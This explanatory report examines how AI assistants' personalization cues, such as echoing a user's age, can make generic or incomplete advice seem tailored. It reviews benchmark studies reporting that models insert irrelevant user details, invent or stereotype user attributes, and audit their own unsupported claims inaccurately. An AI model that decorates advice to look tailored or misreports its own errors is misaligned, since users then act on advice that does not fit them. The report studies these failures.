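# How conversational personalization inflates the perceived applicability of AI answers

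## What it means for an answer to apply to someone's case

Conversational personalization means fitting an AI assistant's wording to the person using it. An assistant may repeat details that the user has given, address the user as "you", or introduce advice with a phrase like "given your situation". Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also store information about a user's background and use it in later conversations (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026, *Personalized to Persuade*). These details may change the advice itself or only its wording. When only the wording changes, a reader may mistake a general answer for one that takes account of her own case. Whether people actually make that mistake is an empirical question.

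A 62-year-old woman has recently gone back to the gym and has a sore knee. She tells an AI assistant this and asks which painkiller to take. She does not mention that she also has chronic kidney disease. Here are three replies she might get.

- Reply A: "Ibuprofen can ease a sore knee. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day. See a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days."
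- Reply B: "Since you're 62 and getting back into the gym, here's what makes sense for your situation. Ibuprofen can ease your sore knee. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day. See a doctor if the pain lasts more than ten days."
- Reply C: "That depends on your kidneys and on what else you take. Do you have kidney disease, or take a diuretic or blood pressure tablets? If so, don't take ibuprofen until you've asked a doctor or pharmacist. At 62 it's worth asking one anyway. If you can take paracetamol, try that first."

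Replies A and B give the same advice on drug, dose and time limit, and both are wrong for her in two ways. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* lists kidney disease and being 60 or older as reasons to ask a doctor before use. The assistant could not have known about her kidneys without asking. It did know her age, which reply B repeats, but the advice would be the same for a 30-year-old.

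### Applicability, accuracy, relevance and trust

An answer is applicable to a person when it holds given all the facts of their case, including any that nobody in the conversation knows. Perceived applicability is how strongly the person believes the answer holds for them. A decisive fact is a fact about the person that, if known, would change the right answer. Kidney disease is decisive for the ibuprofen question, but the gym probably does not affect the choice of painkiller.

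An accurate answer may not apply to the person who asked. The National Kidney Foundation's *Pain Medicines (Analgesics)* states that non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen, are usually safe for occasional use as directed, but that people who know their kidney function has declined should avoid them. The first half of that advice is accurate about people in general but does not apply to the woman with the sore knee. Someone checking reply A against a pharmacology textbook would find no false sentence, so tests of factual accuracy can miss this kind of failure.

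An answer can also be relevant without being applicable. It is relevant when it bears on what the person asked, as all three replies do. Reply B may even seem more relevant than reply A because it mentions the gym, but it is no more applicable.

Trust is an attitude towards the source. Yazan and colleagues separate it from reliance, which they define as following the AI's advice in a decision. The woman could trust the assistant and still notice that it hasn't asked about her kidneys, so its answer may not apply to her. She could also take the tablets despite distrusting it, because her knee hurts. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures neither perceived applicability nor reliance.

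### The parallel in evidence-based medicine

Medical researchers have worked out a version of this problem in detail. Guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they can be of the evidence for a treatment. A panel first specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome it is asking about. It then compares that question with the studies it has. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines "indirectness" as a mismatch between the question and the studies.

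One of their examples comes from the covid-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that two antibody treatments, casirivimab with imdevimab and sotrovimab, reduced mortality, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variants then emerged with a changed spike protein, and in the laboratory the antibodies neutralised them much less well. The trial results were still accurate for the patients who had enrolled, but they no longer applied to new patients, who carried a different virus. The organization's panel then made strong recommendations against both treatments.

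Guyatt and colleagues also say that most mismatches do not matter. If reviewers have no reason to think that a treatment's relative effect differs between men and women, they can apply results from men to women. Differences in age, ethnicity or other illnesses usually do not justify lower certainty either, because true differences in effect between such subgroups are uncommon. Similarly, a personal detail is decisive only if it changes the answer. This weakens the case for worrying about personalization. If most personal details do not change the answer, a generic answer will fit most people, and repeating their details back to them will usually do no harm.

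The parallel is limited because GRADE's reasoning about subgroups concerns relative effects, while a patient has to care about absolute ones. To use invented figures, if a drug doubles everyone's risk of kidney injury, it adds 1 case per 1,000 people among those whose risk starts at 1 in 1,000, and 50 per 1,000 among those whose risk starts at 1 in 20. The sensible decision may differ between these groups even though the relative effect is the same, so a fact can be decisive for a person even where a GRADE panel would see no indirectness.

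GRADE also treats fit as a matter of degree. Reviewers who compared heart valves for patients on dialysis had only very uncertain direct evidence about bleeding. Because mechanical valves require long-term anticoagulation, they turned to five trials of the anticoagulant warfarin against placebo in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The reviewers marked this evidence down for the mismatch but still rated its certainty as moderate. An assistant's answer can likewise fit someone's case poorly and still be better than nothing. Calling an answer either applicable or not is therefore a simplification, though a tolerable one when the decision is itself yes-or-no, such as whether to take a tablet.

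Medical sources use different terms for how well evidence carries over to different populations. *Core GRADE 5* counts a mismatch of populations as indirectness. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence*, a review of rating systems, describes a GRADE-based system endorsed by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. That system reserves "directness" for outcomes and comparisons, and uses "applicability" for populations. This report's usage is closer to the second, except that it concerns a single person rather than a population.

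### Generic answers and incomplete answers

A generic answer uses no facts about the individual, while an incomplete answer leaves out a decisive fact or the condition that depends on it. People confuse the two, and reply A is both, but an answer can easily be one without the other.

*Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a page from the UK National Health Service (NHS), gives everybody the same text, but it is not incomplete in this respect. It says that most adults can use ibuprofen, then lists people for whom it may not be suitable, including anyone with a heart, liver or kidney condition. The woman with the sore knee could find herself on that list. An assistant could instead give her a tailored but incomplete answer, taking proper account of her age and sending her to a pharmacist for that reason, but never mentioning her kidneys.

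Users may leave out the fact that matters because they do not know it is relevant. In a survey by Kidney Care UK, a patient charity, around three quarters of people with chronic kidney disease had not known before their diagnosis that long-term or high-dose use of NSAIDs could harm kidney function. Someone who does not know this has no reason to mention her kidneys when asking about taking an NSAID.

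Many others could not mention them because they do not know about them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimate in *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (2026) that 13% of people aged 45 to 64 have chronic kidney disease, and that 87% of adults who have it do not know. These estimates rest on a single measurement per person, so they may overstate how common the disease is. If awareness in that age group matches awareness overall, about 13 in 100 people that age have the disease and about two of them know it. The direct question in reply C would identify only those two.

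Its other question may catch some of the rest. People generally know whether they take blood pressure tablets, and the CDC estimates that 21% of adults with high blood pressure have chronic kidney disease. The medicines also matter in themselves. *Keeping Kidneys Safe*, from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases (NIDDK), explains that if someone keeps taking blood pressure medicines while dehydrated, their kidneys can struggle to protect themselves, and that NSAIDs can weaken that protection further. So even going to the gym could change the answer, if a hard session left her badly dehydrated. Choosing Wisely Canada, which advises patients on treatment choices, tells people with heart or kidney disease that "there is no simple answer" to which painkiller they should use, because it depends on their health problems and their other drugs. Reply C is based on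 that advice. It can still fail, but it gives the woman a chance to see that her kidneys affect which painkiller is suitable.

### What "personalized" can refer to

Health communication researchers distinguished the parts of a personalized message well before AI assistants existed. The standard framework comes from *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008), which defines "tailoring" as any method of individualizing a communication in the expectation that it will have a larger effect. It divides tailoring into three strategies: personalization, feedback and content matching. The CDC's summary, *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health*, breaks the first two down further. The table applies each part to the sore knee.

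| Part | What the writer does | In a reply about the knee | Must the advice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization: identification | Recognises the reader by name | "Hi Anna" | No |
| Personalization: contextualization | Sets the message in a context that means something to the reader | "For someone getting back into the gym" | No |
| Personalization: raising expectation of customization | Claims that the message is for this reader | "Here's what makes sense for your situation" | No |
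| Feedback: descriptive | Reports what the writer knows about the reader | "You're 62 and your knee is sore" | No |
| Feedback: comparative | Sets the reader beside other people | "Plenty of people your age get sore knees" | No |
| Feedback: evaluative | Interprets the reader's data | "At 62, you have a higher chance of stomach bleeding from ibuprofen" | Not strictly, but it adds a reason for caution |
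| Content matching | Chooses content to suit where the reader stands | "You're worried about losing momentum, so here are exercises that spare the knee" | Some content must, though the drug advice need not |

Everything down to comparative feedback can be added to a text without changing its advice. The CDC summary includes a sample message encouraging a parent to exercise more, and labels each of its seven parts. Two are personalization, and four are descriptive feedback on the parent's activity level, wish to be a role model for two young children, lack of time, and fear of injury. Only the last part, a list of strategies for those two obstacles, is content matching. A writer could replace that list with stock exercise tips and leave the other six parts unchanged.

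Content matching does not guarantee applicability either. In the framework of Hawkins and colleagues, it means tailoring a message to what determines whether a person will act, such as knowledge, expectations, skills and confidence. A message can match all of these perfectly and still push someone towards taking the wrong tablet. The framework was meant to explain how messages influence health behaviour, mostly on the assumption that the behaviour is a good idea.

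In *mHealth Apps for Dementia Caregivers*, Zou, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that some real products use the parts separately. Of the 35 apps they examined, two used personalization alone, four used content matching alone, and two used all three strategies; the remaining 27 used none. Experimenters can also test the parts separately. *Examining the (In)effectiveness of Personalized Communication* compared a generic digital newsletter with versions that used identification, raised expectation, contextualization, or all three, among 289 participants. The personalized versions were no more persuasive than the generic one, so the popularity of these cues among marketers is not good evidence that they work.

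*Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* (ten Klooster, Kip and colleagues, 2024) collects 28 definitions of tailoring and 16 of personalization, some of them contradictory. It also distinguishes between claiming that information is relevant and supplying relevant information. Telling readers that information is "especially designed for you" only communicates that it is relevant. Some designers instead use "personalization" to mean supplying relevant information, for example by giving arguments for eating fruit only to people who have said that they eat none. *Unlikely Storyteller*, a study of medical advice from language models, similarly contrasts personalization that helps patients weigh their options with "merely decorating advice with contextual flourishes".

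A personalization cue is wording that suggests an answer is meant for the person reading it. Echoing, or repeating details the user has given, is one kind of cue. Content tailoring, by contrast, is choosing or changing the substance of an answer (what it recommends, to whom, and on what conditions) because of facts about the person. Reply B has cues but no content tailoring. Reply C asks about facts that would change the advice and uses her age.

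The boundary is not always this clear. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, an assistant told some participants that it would explain things based on their background, then used analogies and terms from their field. Its arguments were the same for everyone, so by the definition above the substance did not change. But a good analogy might help a reader understand an argument better, which could be a real benefit.

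### The claim as an argument

With these terms, the worry about personalized answers becomes five premises and a conclusion.

1. A reply can contain personalization cues without any content tailoring.
2. Cues raise perceived personalization, the reader's belief that the assistant made the reply for her.
3. Higher perceived personalization raises perceived applicability.
4. Higher perceived applicability raises reliance.
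5. Replies with cues often miss a decisive fact.

People act on advice that does not hold for their case more often when it comes with personalization cues than when the same advice comes without them.

Reply B shows that what premise 1 describes is possible. Benchmarks of model behaviour can address how often assistants write like reply B, and that frequency also determines whether readers are being unreasonable. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's answers fit the people who get them, and that cues appear in 80% of the answers that fit and 40% of those that do not. A reader who sees a cue should then raise her estimate from 70% to about 82%, because cues are more common in answers that fit. If cues were equally common in both kinds of answer, she should keep her estimate at 70%. A human pharmacist who mentions your age has probably considered it. Someone who expects the same of an assistant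 is making a sensible inference, which fails only if the assistant mentions details more freely than it uses them.

The second premise is about how the reader believes a message was produced. Experiments that gave everyone identical text but told only some readers it was written for them have shown that this belief can be false. Premise 3 seems the weakest to me. The woman may accept that reply B is for her and still notice that she was never asked about her kidneys. Yazan and colleagues describe two ways personalization might work, based on a theory of persuasion called the Elaboration Likelihood Model. In one, familiar framing acts as a shortcut to trust, which would lead to more mistaken acceptance. In the other, a sense of personal relevance makes people think harder about the message, which could lead to less mistaken acceptance if it brings the missing fact to mind.

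Premises 2 to 4 also form a chain, and effects shrink along chains. In the simplest model, each step passes on a fixed fraction of the change before it, and the cue affects behaviour only through these steps. If a cue raises perceived personalization by half a standard deviation, and each of the two later steps passes on 40% of the change, then reliance rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 standard deviations. A cue can therefore have a large effect on whether people feel that a message is for them and almost no effect on what they do, so evidence of the first effect is not evidence of the second.

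The first four premises would make people rely more on good and bad answers alike. That would do harm only if enough of the answers miss something that matters, which is the fifth premise. GRADE's experience with subgroups suggests that how often this happens will vary a great deal by topic. It should be common in answers about drugs and kidneys, and rare in advice on removing a wine stain.

### Measuring inflation

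"Inflation" needs an exact meaning, because a cue that makes people accept more answers may be doing them a favour. Hold the substance of an answer fixed. Among the people it does not fit, take the share who judge it applicable when it comes with a cue, and subtract the share who judge it applicable when it comes without one:

Inflation = P(judged applicable | does not fit, cue) − P(judged applicable | does not fit, no cue)

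Both shares are calculated only among people whom the answer does not fit. The cue must cause the difference between the shares, so an experimenter has to assign the two versions at random. The versions must also differ only in the cue, because a changed dose or an added warning could affect the result too.

Suppose that 100 people with sore joints get the same advice, and that it fits 70 of them. All the figures below are invented.

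| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Judge it applicable, and it fits (out of 70) | 42 (60%) | 56 (80%) |
| Judge it applicable, and it does not fit (out of 30) | 9 (30%) | 18 (60%) |
| Judge correctly either way (out of 100) | 63 | 68 |
| Mistaken share of all who judge it applicable | 9 of 51 (18%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |

Suppose an answer fits 70 of 100 people, and a personalization cue raises acceptance from 60% to 80% among those 70 and from 30% to 60% among the other 30. Inflation is the rise among people the answer does not fit, here 30 percentage points. The cue also leads 14 more people to accept advice that is right for them, and the total number of correct judgements rises from 63 to 68. An experimenter who reported only overall correctness would conclude that the cue helps, and one who reported only that total acceptance rose from 51 to 74 could not tell whether it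 helps or harms. The gap in acceptance between the two groups narrows from 30 points to 20, so people become worse at telling whether the answer fits them.

Nine people mistakenly accept the answer even without the cue. Their errors come from the answer being incomplete, not from inflation. Removing the cue from reply B would therefore reduce mistaken acceptances only from 18 to nine.

Whether the cue helps overall depends on how much good or harm each outcome does. The cue brings 14 extra correct acceptances and nine extra mistaken ones, so it is harmful overall if a mistaken acceptance does more than 14/9, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a correct one does good. This threshold rises with the share of people the advice fits. If the advice fitted 87 people in 100, as it would if kidney disease were the only decisive fact and were as common as the CDC estimates for ages 45 to 64, the same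 percentages would give about 17 extra correct acceptances and four extra mistaken ones, and the threshold would be about 4.5. The harm could easily be that much greater for a sore knee, because someone who wrongly turns down ibuprofen can often take paracetamol instead, while NIDDK lists acute kidney injury as a possible result of wrongly taking it.

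## Mentioning a user's details versus using them

The worry about reply B rests on the claims that assistants put personal details into a reply without changing the advice, and that such replies often miss a fact that matters. Researchers can check much of this without studying readers, by giving a model information about a user, or withholding some, and looking at what it writes.

### How details reach the model

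A language model keeps no record of a user between conversations, so anything it writes about them comes from the text in its input or is a guess. An assistant such as ChatGPT takes four steps to assemble that input and answer.

1. Software outside the model stores notes about the user. Some are things she has asked it to remember, such as her name or her diet, to take the examples in OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* A background process, which the company introduces in OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), also reads her past chats and writes a running summary of them.
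2. When she sends a question, the system picks out the notes that seem relevant to it.
3. The system joins those notes to any standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new question, which makes one long text.
4. The model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece in light of the whole text.

Suppose the text for the woman with the sore knee includes the words "62, recently went back to the gym". The model can write "since you're 62" just by copying a phrase into a place where such phrases often appear. To use her age, it has to connect both age and ibuprofen with stomach bleeding, then change what it recommends. Nothing in the fourth step makes the model do this reasoning when it copies the phrase. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which gives them a chance to make the connection but doesn't guarantee that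 they will.

The second step can fail too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated assistant for *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. A router first decides whether a question calls for memories. If it does, the system retrieves the three stored passages closest in meaning to the question. But closeness in meaning is a poor guide to importance. A note about kidney disease does not much resemble a question about a knee, so the system could leave it out of the input even if the woman had mentioned her kidneys months earlier.

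*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared several ways of picking relevant user details with the majority view of three human annotators. Similarity of meaning was a poor guide, scoring 0.38 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding relevant details and penalises picking irrelevant ones. Language models did better, with the best scoring about 0.5, but they marked 40% to 60% of details as relevant, while each annotator marked around 20%. A system that selects details this way gives the model many irrelevant ones to mention.

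Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that the controls vary by plan and region, the sources can include files and connected email, and ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. Wang and colleagues list Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the other commercial systems with lasting memory. ChatGPT may also list sources under a reply, such as an earlier chat, but the list can be incomplete and does not show whether the advice would have been different without that chat.

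### Details with no bearing on the question

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models mention irrelevant details about the user. Their framework, PRISK, uses questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking, such as what gross domestic product (GDP) measures. Each model answers under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile, with memories of earlier chats, or with both. The profile has ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. The memories are loosely related to the question but do not help answer it. A second model scores each reply from 1 (heavy use of irrelevant details) to 5 (no superfluous reference to the user), and the researchers rescale the scores to 0 to 100.

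| Score for avoiding irrelevant details | No context | Memory | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 100 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99.3 | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 98.6 | 10.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 12.0 | 15.6 |
| Average of all 13 models | 100 | 95.4 | 50.9 | 54.0 |

With both kinds of context, the average score falls by 45.9 points. This drop gives the minimum share of replies that contained a superfluous reference, not the actual share. A clean reply scores 100 and no reply scores below zero, so a model that averages 54 can have written at most 54% clean replies. Averaged over the 13 models, at least 46% of replies therefore contained a superfluous reference. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the minimum is 84%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the same arithmetic gives a maximum of 14% if the judge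 used only whole-number scores, because each reply with a superfluous reference then lost at least 25 points.

The profile caused almost all of the drop in scores. Memory alone lowered them by less than five points on average, but that result may make memory systems look better than they are, because the router could retrieve no memories when a question didn't need them, such as one about GDP. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which their makers have since replaced. Six annotators who checked a sample of the judge's scores on irrelevant details agreed with about 90% of them.

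Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into types. In one type, "superficial attribute injection", the model gives a standard answer and adds a detail from the user's profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained GDP to a widowed 55-to-64-year-old, then added "Given your background as a retired police officer" and compared GDP to a city's crime statistics. This is a pure example of reply B's fault, because the explanation would suit anyone.

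Other failures went further. In "advice inflation", the model turned a factual question into personal guidance. Asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered condolences for a grandparent's death and explained why liquidity mattered for the inheritance. In "unsolicited care provision", the model answered the question and then added help the user hadn't asked for. When a student asked what a balance sheet shows, the model also suggested that she contact her college's counselling services.

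The models could often recognise these details as irrelevant when prompted to check. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues had five of them reason about whether the question required the profile and memories before answering it. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 21.5 to 81.0. The models had been mentioning the details without first working out whether they mattered, which fits the account of copying and reasoning as separate operations.

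A model can also personalize with details that the user never gave. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set them six tasks, ranging from choosing a $100 birthday gift to describing the user's apartment. In this benchmark, MirageBench, a separate judge model sorted 143,616 claims about users into restatements of the three facts, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes, and inventions. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were stereotypes or inventions, and every model fell between 35% and 49%.

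The tasks explain much of that. Nobody can describe a stranger's home from three facts without making things up, and the judge counted such claims as unsupported even when the task demanded them. The rate was 58% for the apartment task but 27% for the gift task, which is closer to ordinary advice. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer about the user, the judge faulted 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences, depending on the model.

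Sun and colleagues also had each model audit its own claims. The rank correlation between the self-audits and the judge was −0.60, so the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most. Qwen3-8B, for example, flagged 13% of its own claims, while the judge flagged 49%. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the negative correlation could be due to chance. Even so, the results give a user little reason to choose an assistant because it reports few unsupported claims. A user can at least catch an invented apartment, because she knows where she lives. She can't catch a problem in Reply B the same way, since everything it says about her is true.

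### Details that should change the answer

A user's profile is no help in answering PRISK's questions. Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test. They gave five models details that most of their annotators had judged relevant to a request, and asked the same annotators to compare each personalized reply with a generic one. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized replies to be no better than the generic ones and preferred the other 45.4%. Even the two best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged only slightly above the neutral midpoint. The details came from real people's conversations, but paid strangers judged the replies. The people themselves might have rated them differently.

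Zhang and colleagues describe a fault called "mechanical attribute invocation", in which a reply opens with something like "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continues as it would have for anyone. Human annotators rated replies that explicitly mentioned a user's details almost the same as replies that did not, with a gap of 0.03 on a five-point scale. Several language models used as judges preferred the explicit mentions. Across the five models, the more often a model mentioned details in its own replies, the more it tended to favor mentions when judging (a correlation of 0.90). Developers who use such judges to train or select assistants could therefore be encouraging a habit that these human raters did not value.

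Using a person's details can still make answers safer. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with facts about the person asking, such as her age and her anxiety. Six models answered with and without those facts. The facts raised the average safety rating by 43.2%, from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, though some helped much more than others.

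Part of that improvement may come from cues. The researchers used GPT-4o as an evaluator, and the rating combines sensitivity to risk, emotional empathy and how well the reply suits the user's context. A reply that acknowledges the woman's anxiety could score higher on empathy while giving her the same advice. Still, the models could not adjust to a history of self-harm, another attribute in PENGUIN, until somebody told them about it.

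OpenAI's *Dreaming* contains paired replies that show both echoing and use. In one pair, a user asks what to buy so that underwater flashes will set their own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names the one trigger that suits the user's camera housing and preferred flash, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both of the user's flashes. This is content tailoring, because a user with a different camera would need a different product.

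The other pair concerns a few free days in Singapore. With memory, ChatGPT says it will build the plan around the user's known constraints, including a love of wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning. The second day changes from temples and street food to a bird park and a night safari. The first day is Gardens by the Bay in both versions, but in the personalized one ChatGPT adds that the conservatories suit the user because they are photogenic and climate-controlled. The reason is sound, but it did not produce the recommendation, since the generic plan also included the gardens. A reader who saw only the personalized plan could not tell which day had changed because of their details.

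The company chose those examples to promote the feature, and its own test results are less flattering. From 2025 to 2026, ChatGPT's score for factual recall about users rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and its score for following their preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, as Windows Report noted in *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These are large gains, but ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) tested inexpensive models on evidence about invented users, scattered across records from phone apps. The models had to keep track of changes, infer patterns and respect the user's constraints when deciding whether to act. They got fewer than 60% of the cases right, and fewer than 10% right in all three attempts.

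Tailoring an answer's content to a user can also leave out options that would suit them. Wang and colleagues asked models for open-ended advice on behalf of 50 invented people and measured what share of the options useful to each person the models mentioned. The models mentioned 71% to 87% of these options without personal context, but 22% to 51% when given a profile and memories. The omitted options varied with attributes such as gender and age.

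### Facts that nobody mentioned

Memory and profiles can only supply what the user has disclosed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people must decide for themselves what to tell a model. The study gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

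When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed, and in seven of those 16 the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. These participants had every relevant fact on the page in front of them. The woman with the sore knee is in a worse position because she may not know that kidneys matter or that hers are failing.

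Missing facts, however, account for less than half of the shortfall. In conversation, the models still named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, so about 26 percentage points of the shortfall came from the model having less information or misreading what it had. At least another 34 points came from participants leaving out a condition that the model had already named. These participants do not seem to have accepted whatever the assistant told them. The three models are also old, and current ones may get more details from users.

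HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of health conversations, scores replies against criteria that physicians wrote. One group of criteria covers context awareness, which includes asking follow-up questions when information is missing, as *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) explains. *InclusionMed* (2026) dropped the original benchmark because it no longer separates models well, and instead used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians.

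The collaboration reported results for ten leading models on eight types of criterion. Gathering and clarifying information was the weakest type, with a median pass rate of 66.1%. It came last for seven of the ten models, and even the best, GPT-6 Astra, reached only 74.2%. Adapting to context and available resources was the strongest type, at 79.7%, although that figure rests on very few criteria. So the best current models adapt fairly well to the facts they have but are worse at finding out the ones they lack. But information gathering was only about six points below medical accuracy, which had a median of 72.4%. The people asking were also clinicians, who know better than most patients what to mention.

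A prompt can improve on models' default behaviour. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) includes one that tells a model to identify missing information that could change the answer and to check the question for mistaken premises. All four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with that prompt than without it.

The strongest models generally ask for missing information when a task explicitly offers that option. *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, has 1,362 cases that lack a needed fact. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked roughly one question per case. Some weaker models often didn't ask, and three models specialised for medicine almost never did. Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but seldom identified the missing fact, so asking a question doesn't prove that a model has found the gap.

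*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) provides evidence of how often this matters in real use, based on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated the safety of each health conversation twice, first on its own and then with what the user had revealed in earlier chats, such as a chronic illness or a past operation. In every country, about one in four conversations rated low-risk on their own were rated high-risk with this background.

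Conversations about fitness changed most. The share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, because advice on fasting or heavy lifting that suits most people can injure someone with an ulcer or a surgical history. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella concluded from the risky conversations they examined that ChatGPT had used what it knew about users to adjust its tone and content, but had given no extra warnings or referrals. These replies to real users are close to reply B.

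The one-in-four figure covers only conversations with enough earlier history to build a profile. There were 5,657 of these, and they were riskier than average to begin with. A judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may also become stricter about everything. The histories begin in December 2022, more than two years before ChatGPT could draw freely on past chats, so in many of the earlier conversations the decisive fact was in the user's history but not in the model's input. The model could not have used that fact without asking the user.

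### What a mention is worth as evidence

A reader could still fairly treat a mention of her age, like a pharmacist's, as evidence that the assistant took it into account. How much it should count depends on a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = P(mention | details considered) / P(mention | details not considered)

Here, "considered" means that the system worked out whether the reader's details change the answer. The reader updates her belief by multiplying her prior odds that it did so by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves her belief unchanged.

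Suppose a writer mentions personal details out of habit in a share *h* of replies, whether or not the writer has considered those details. Suppose also that considering the details leads the writer to mention them in 60% of the remaining replies. The probability of a mention is then *h* without consideration and *h* + 0.6(1 − *h*) with it, so the ratio of the second to the first is 1 + 0.6(1 − *h*)/*h*. The table shows how a mention changes the belief of a reader who starts out thinking it equally likely that her details were considered or ignored. The figures are invented.

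| Mentions out of habit (*h*) | Mentions when considered | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a mention, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 12.4 | 93% |
| 25% | 70% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 80% | 92% | 1.15 | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

The top row might describe a busy pharmacist, who has little reason to mention a customer's age unless it is relevant to the medicine. A model can easily add "since you're 62" to any reply. As it does so more often, the ratio falls towards 1, though considering the details still makes a mention more likely in every row but the last.

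PRISK's questions gave real models no reason to mention the user, so its rates of superfluous references give a rough estimate of *h*. At the average rate of 46%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.46, or about 2.2, even for a model that always mentions the details it has considered. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with a rate of 84%, the limit is about 1.2. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned details out of habit in at most 14% of replies, so its mentions could have a ratio of 7 or more. The objection may therefore hold for some assistants but not others.

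These limits assume that models behave the same way when a question does depend on the user, which may not be true. Instructions also matter. In PRISK, at least 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies contained a superfluous reference when it had a profile and memories. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same model explicitly mentioned the user's details in only 5% of its replies, although those details were relevant. A user can't tell which of these behaviors the company's hidden instructions have produced in her assistant.

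She wants to know whether the answer applies to her, and considering her known details makes that more likely but does not guarantee it. Suppose that answers apply to 85% of people when the assistant has considered their details and to 65% when it has not. If she starts with even odds that the assistant considered hers, she should expect a 75% chance that the answer applies to her. A mention from the pharmacist in the top row raises this to 84%, and a mention from a writer with an 80% habit raises it to 76%. Even if she were certain that the assistant had considered her details, the chance would be only 85%, because some answers depend on a fact she never gave, such as the state of her kidneys.

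## Identical text presented as made for the reader

A careful reader learns little from a mention of her age if the assistant mentions everyone's age. Ordinary readers may be less careful, and psychologists began studying that possibility in the 1940s. In the cleanest experiments, everyone gets the same text, and researchers vary only whom people believe it is for. If people think the text fits them better when they believe it is for them, that supports premise 3, that perceived personalization raises perceived applicability. In other experiments, researchers add names and personal details to a text without changing its substance, as in reply B. Those experiments also bear on premise 2, that such cues make people believe the text is for them.

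### The Barnum effect

Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, recalls meeting a nightclub graphologist who claimed he could read character from handwriting because his clients agreed with his readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded, and he demonstrated this on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class.

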